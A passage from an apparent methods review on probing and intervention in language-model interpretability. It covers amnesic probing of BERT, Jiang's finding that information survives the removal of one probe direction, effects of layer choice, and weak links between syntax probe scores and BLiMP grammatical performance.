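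The evidence that BERT uses basic parts of speech is strong, since removing them lowered accuracy by about 32 points and removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. For dependencies, the random control lowered accuracy nearly as much as the real removal, because both deleted almost the whole vector. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words. When they hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context, both kinds of removal left it with the same accuracy, 4.67%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

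A second control checks whether the removal deleted more than the target property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and trained its output layer to use them. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for basic parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so removing dependencies had also deleted other useful information.

In the opposite case, a probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. The researchers suspected that BERT uses the information in earlier layers. When they masked the words and removed the information from one layer at a time, removing it from the middle layers had some effect. The null result at the last layer was therefore not evidence that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

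Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words (about 0.09 across six properties, p = 0.871). But with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant, so this result adds almost nothing to their individual examples, which show that a readable property need not matter at a given layer.

### A probe can recover after the deletion

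Many studies use a simpler intervention. They remove only the single direction that a probe found, and if the model's behaviour doesn't change, they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. Jiang shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a representation stores a property y twice,

h = (y, y),

and the probe happens to read the first entry. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second entry perfectly. If later layers also read the second entry, the model's behaviour will stay the same even though it depends entirely on y.

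Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting nested brackets. After removing the original probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the deletion had disabled the old probe without removing the information.

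Jiang then kept removing directions until probes approached chance or 100 directions were gone, and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Some of this damage is expected, because the probes, mostly at the last layer, were trained to predict the same answer that the networks had learned to give, and removing that information should hurt the networks' performance. But the experiment shows that the earlier null results were due to the intervention rather than the networks.

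The number of removed directions also matters in the bracket task. Removing 100 of a transformer's 128 dimensions reduced its accuracy above chance by 93%, but removing 100 random dimensions also reduced it by 59%. Removing 32 directions reduced it by 83%, compared with 4% for random removal, which is much better evidence that the model relied on the chosen directions.

Training a new probe after every intervention is cheap and makes the result easier to interpret.

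| New probe after the removal | Behaviour changes more than with random directions | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Still reads the property | The model is sensitive to the removed direction, but the property is still there | No conclusion about whether the model uses the property |
| Falls to chance | The model needs something in the removed directions, perhaps the property | No sign that the model needs the linearly readable form at this layer |

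Even when a new linear probe falls to chance after a property is removed, the property may survive in a nonlinear form. One of Jiang's networks still solved the odd-or-even task perfectly well after the removal, although a new linear probe got only 51.4% right. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed basic parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had evidently made the information linearly readable again.

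The choice of layer can also produce a null result. In the bracket task, several layers often had perfect probe scores, so the choice of "best" layer was arbitrary. For one architecture, the selected layer was the third in some training runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction eliminated 12% to 14% of above-chance accuracy at one of these layers and none at the other. Averaging the runs would make this difference between layers look like a difference between networks.

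### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

Instead of intervening, researchers can check whether models with better probe scores also behave better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, did this for syntax in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover sentences' grammatical trees. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

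None of the probes significantly predicted the models' overall BLiMP scores (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to was significantly linked to any of the syntax probes. The researchers are cautious about this link because a control probe that learned similarities in word meaning instead of syntax significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. A single correlation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

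The paper concludes that probing does "not at all" predict performance on targeted tests, a stronger claim than its comparison of 32 models supports. For the standard structural probe, the reported fit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Several of the models belong to the same family, which makes the effective sample smaller than 32.

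For each pair in four especially difficult BLiMP sets, the researchers checked whether the structural probe had found the grammatical link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and whether the model had preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the sets, the two outcomes disagreed for roughly 40% to 60% of the pairs in most models. A probe's failure to find a link was thus a poor guide to whether the model would get the sentence right. The study included no interventions, so it can't show whether the models used a form of syntax that the probes missed or solved these pairs in some other way.
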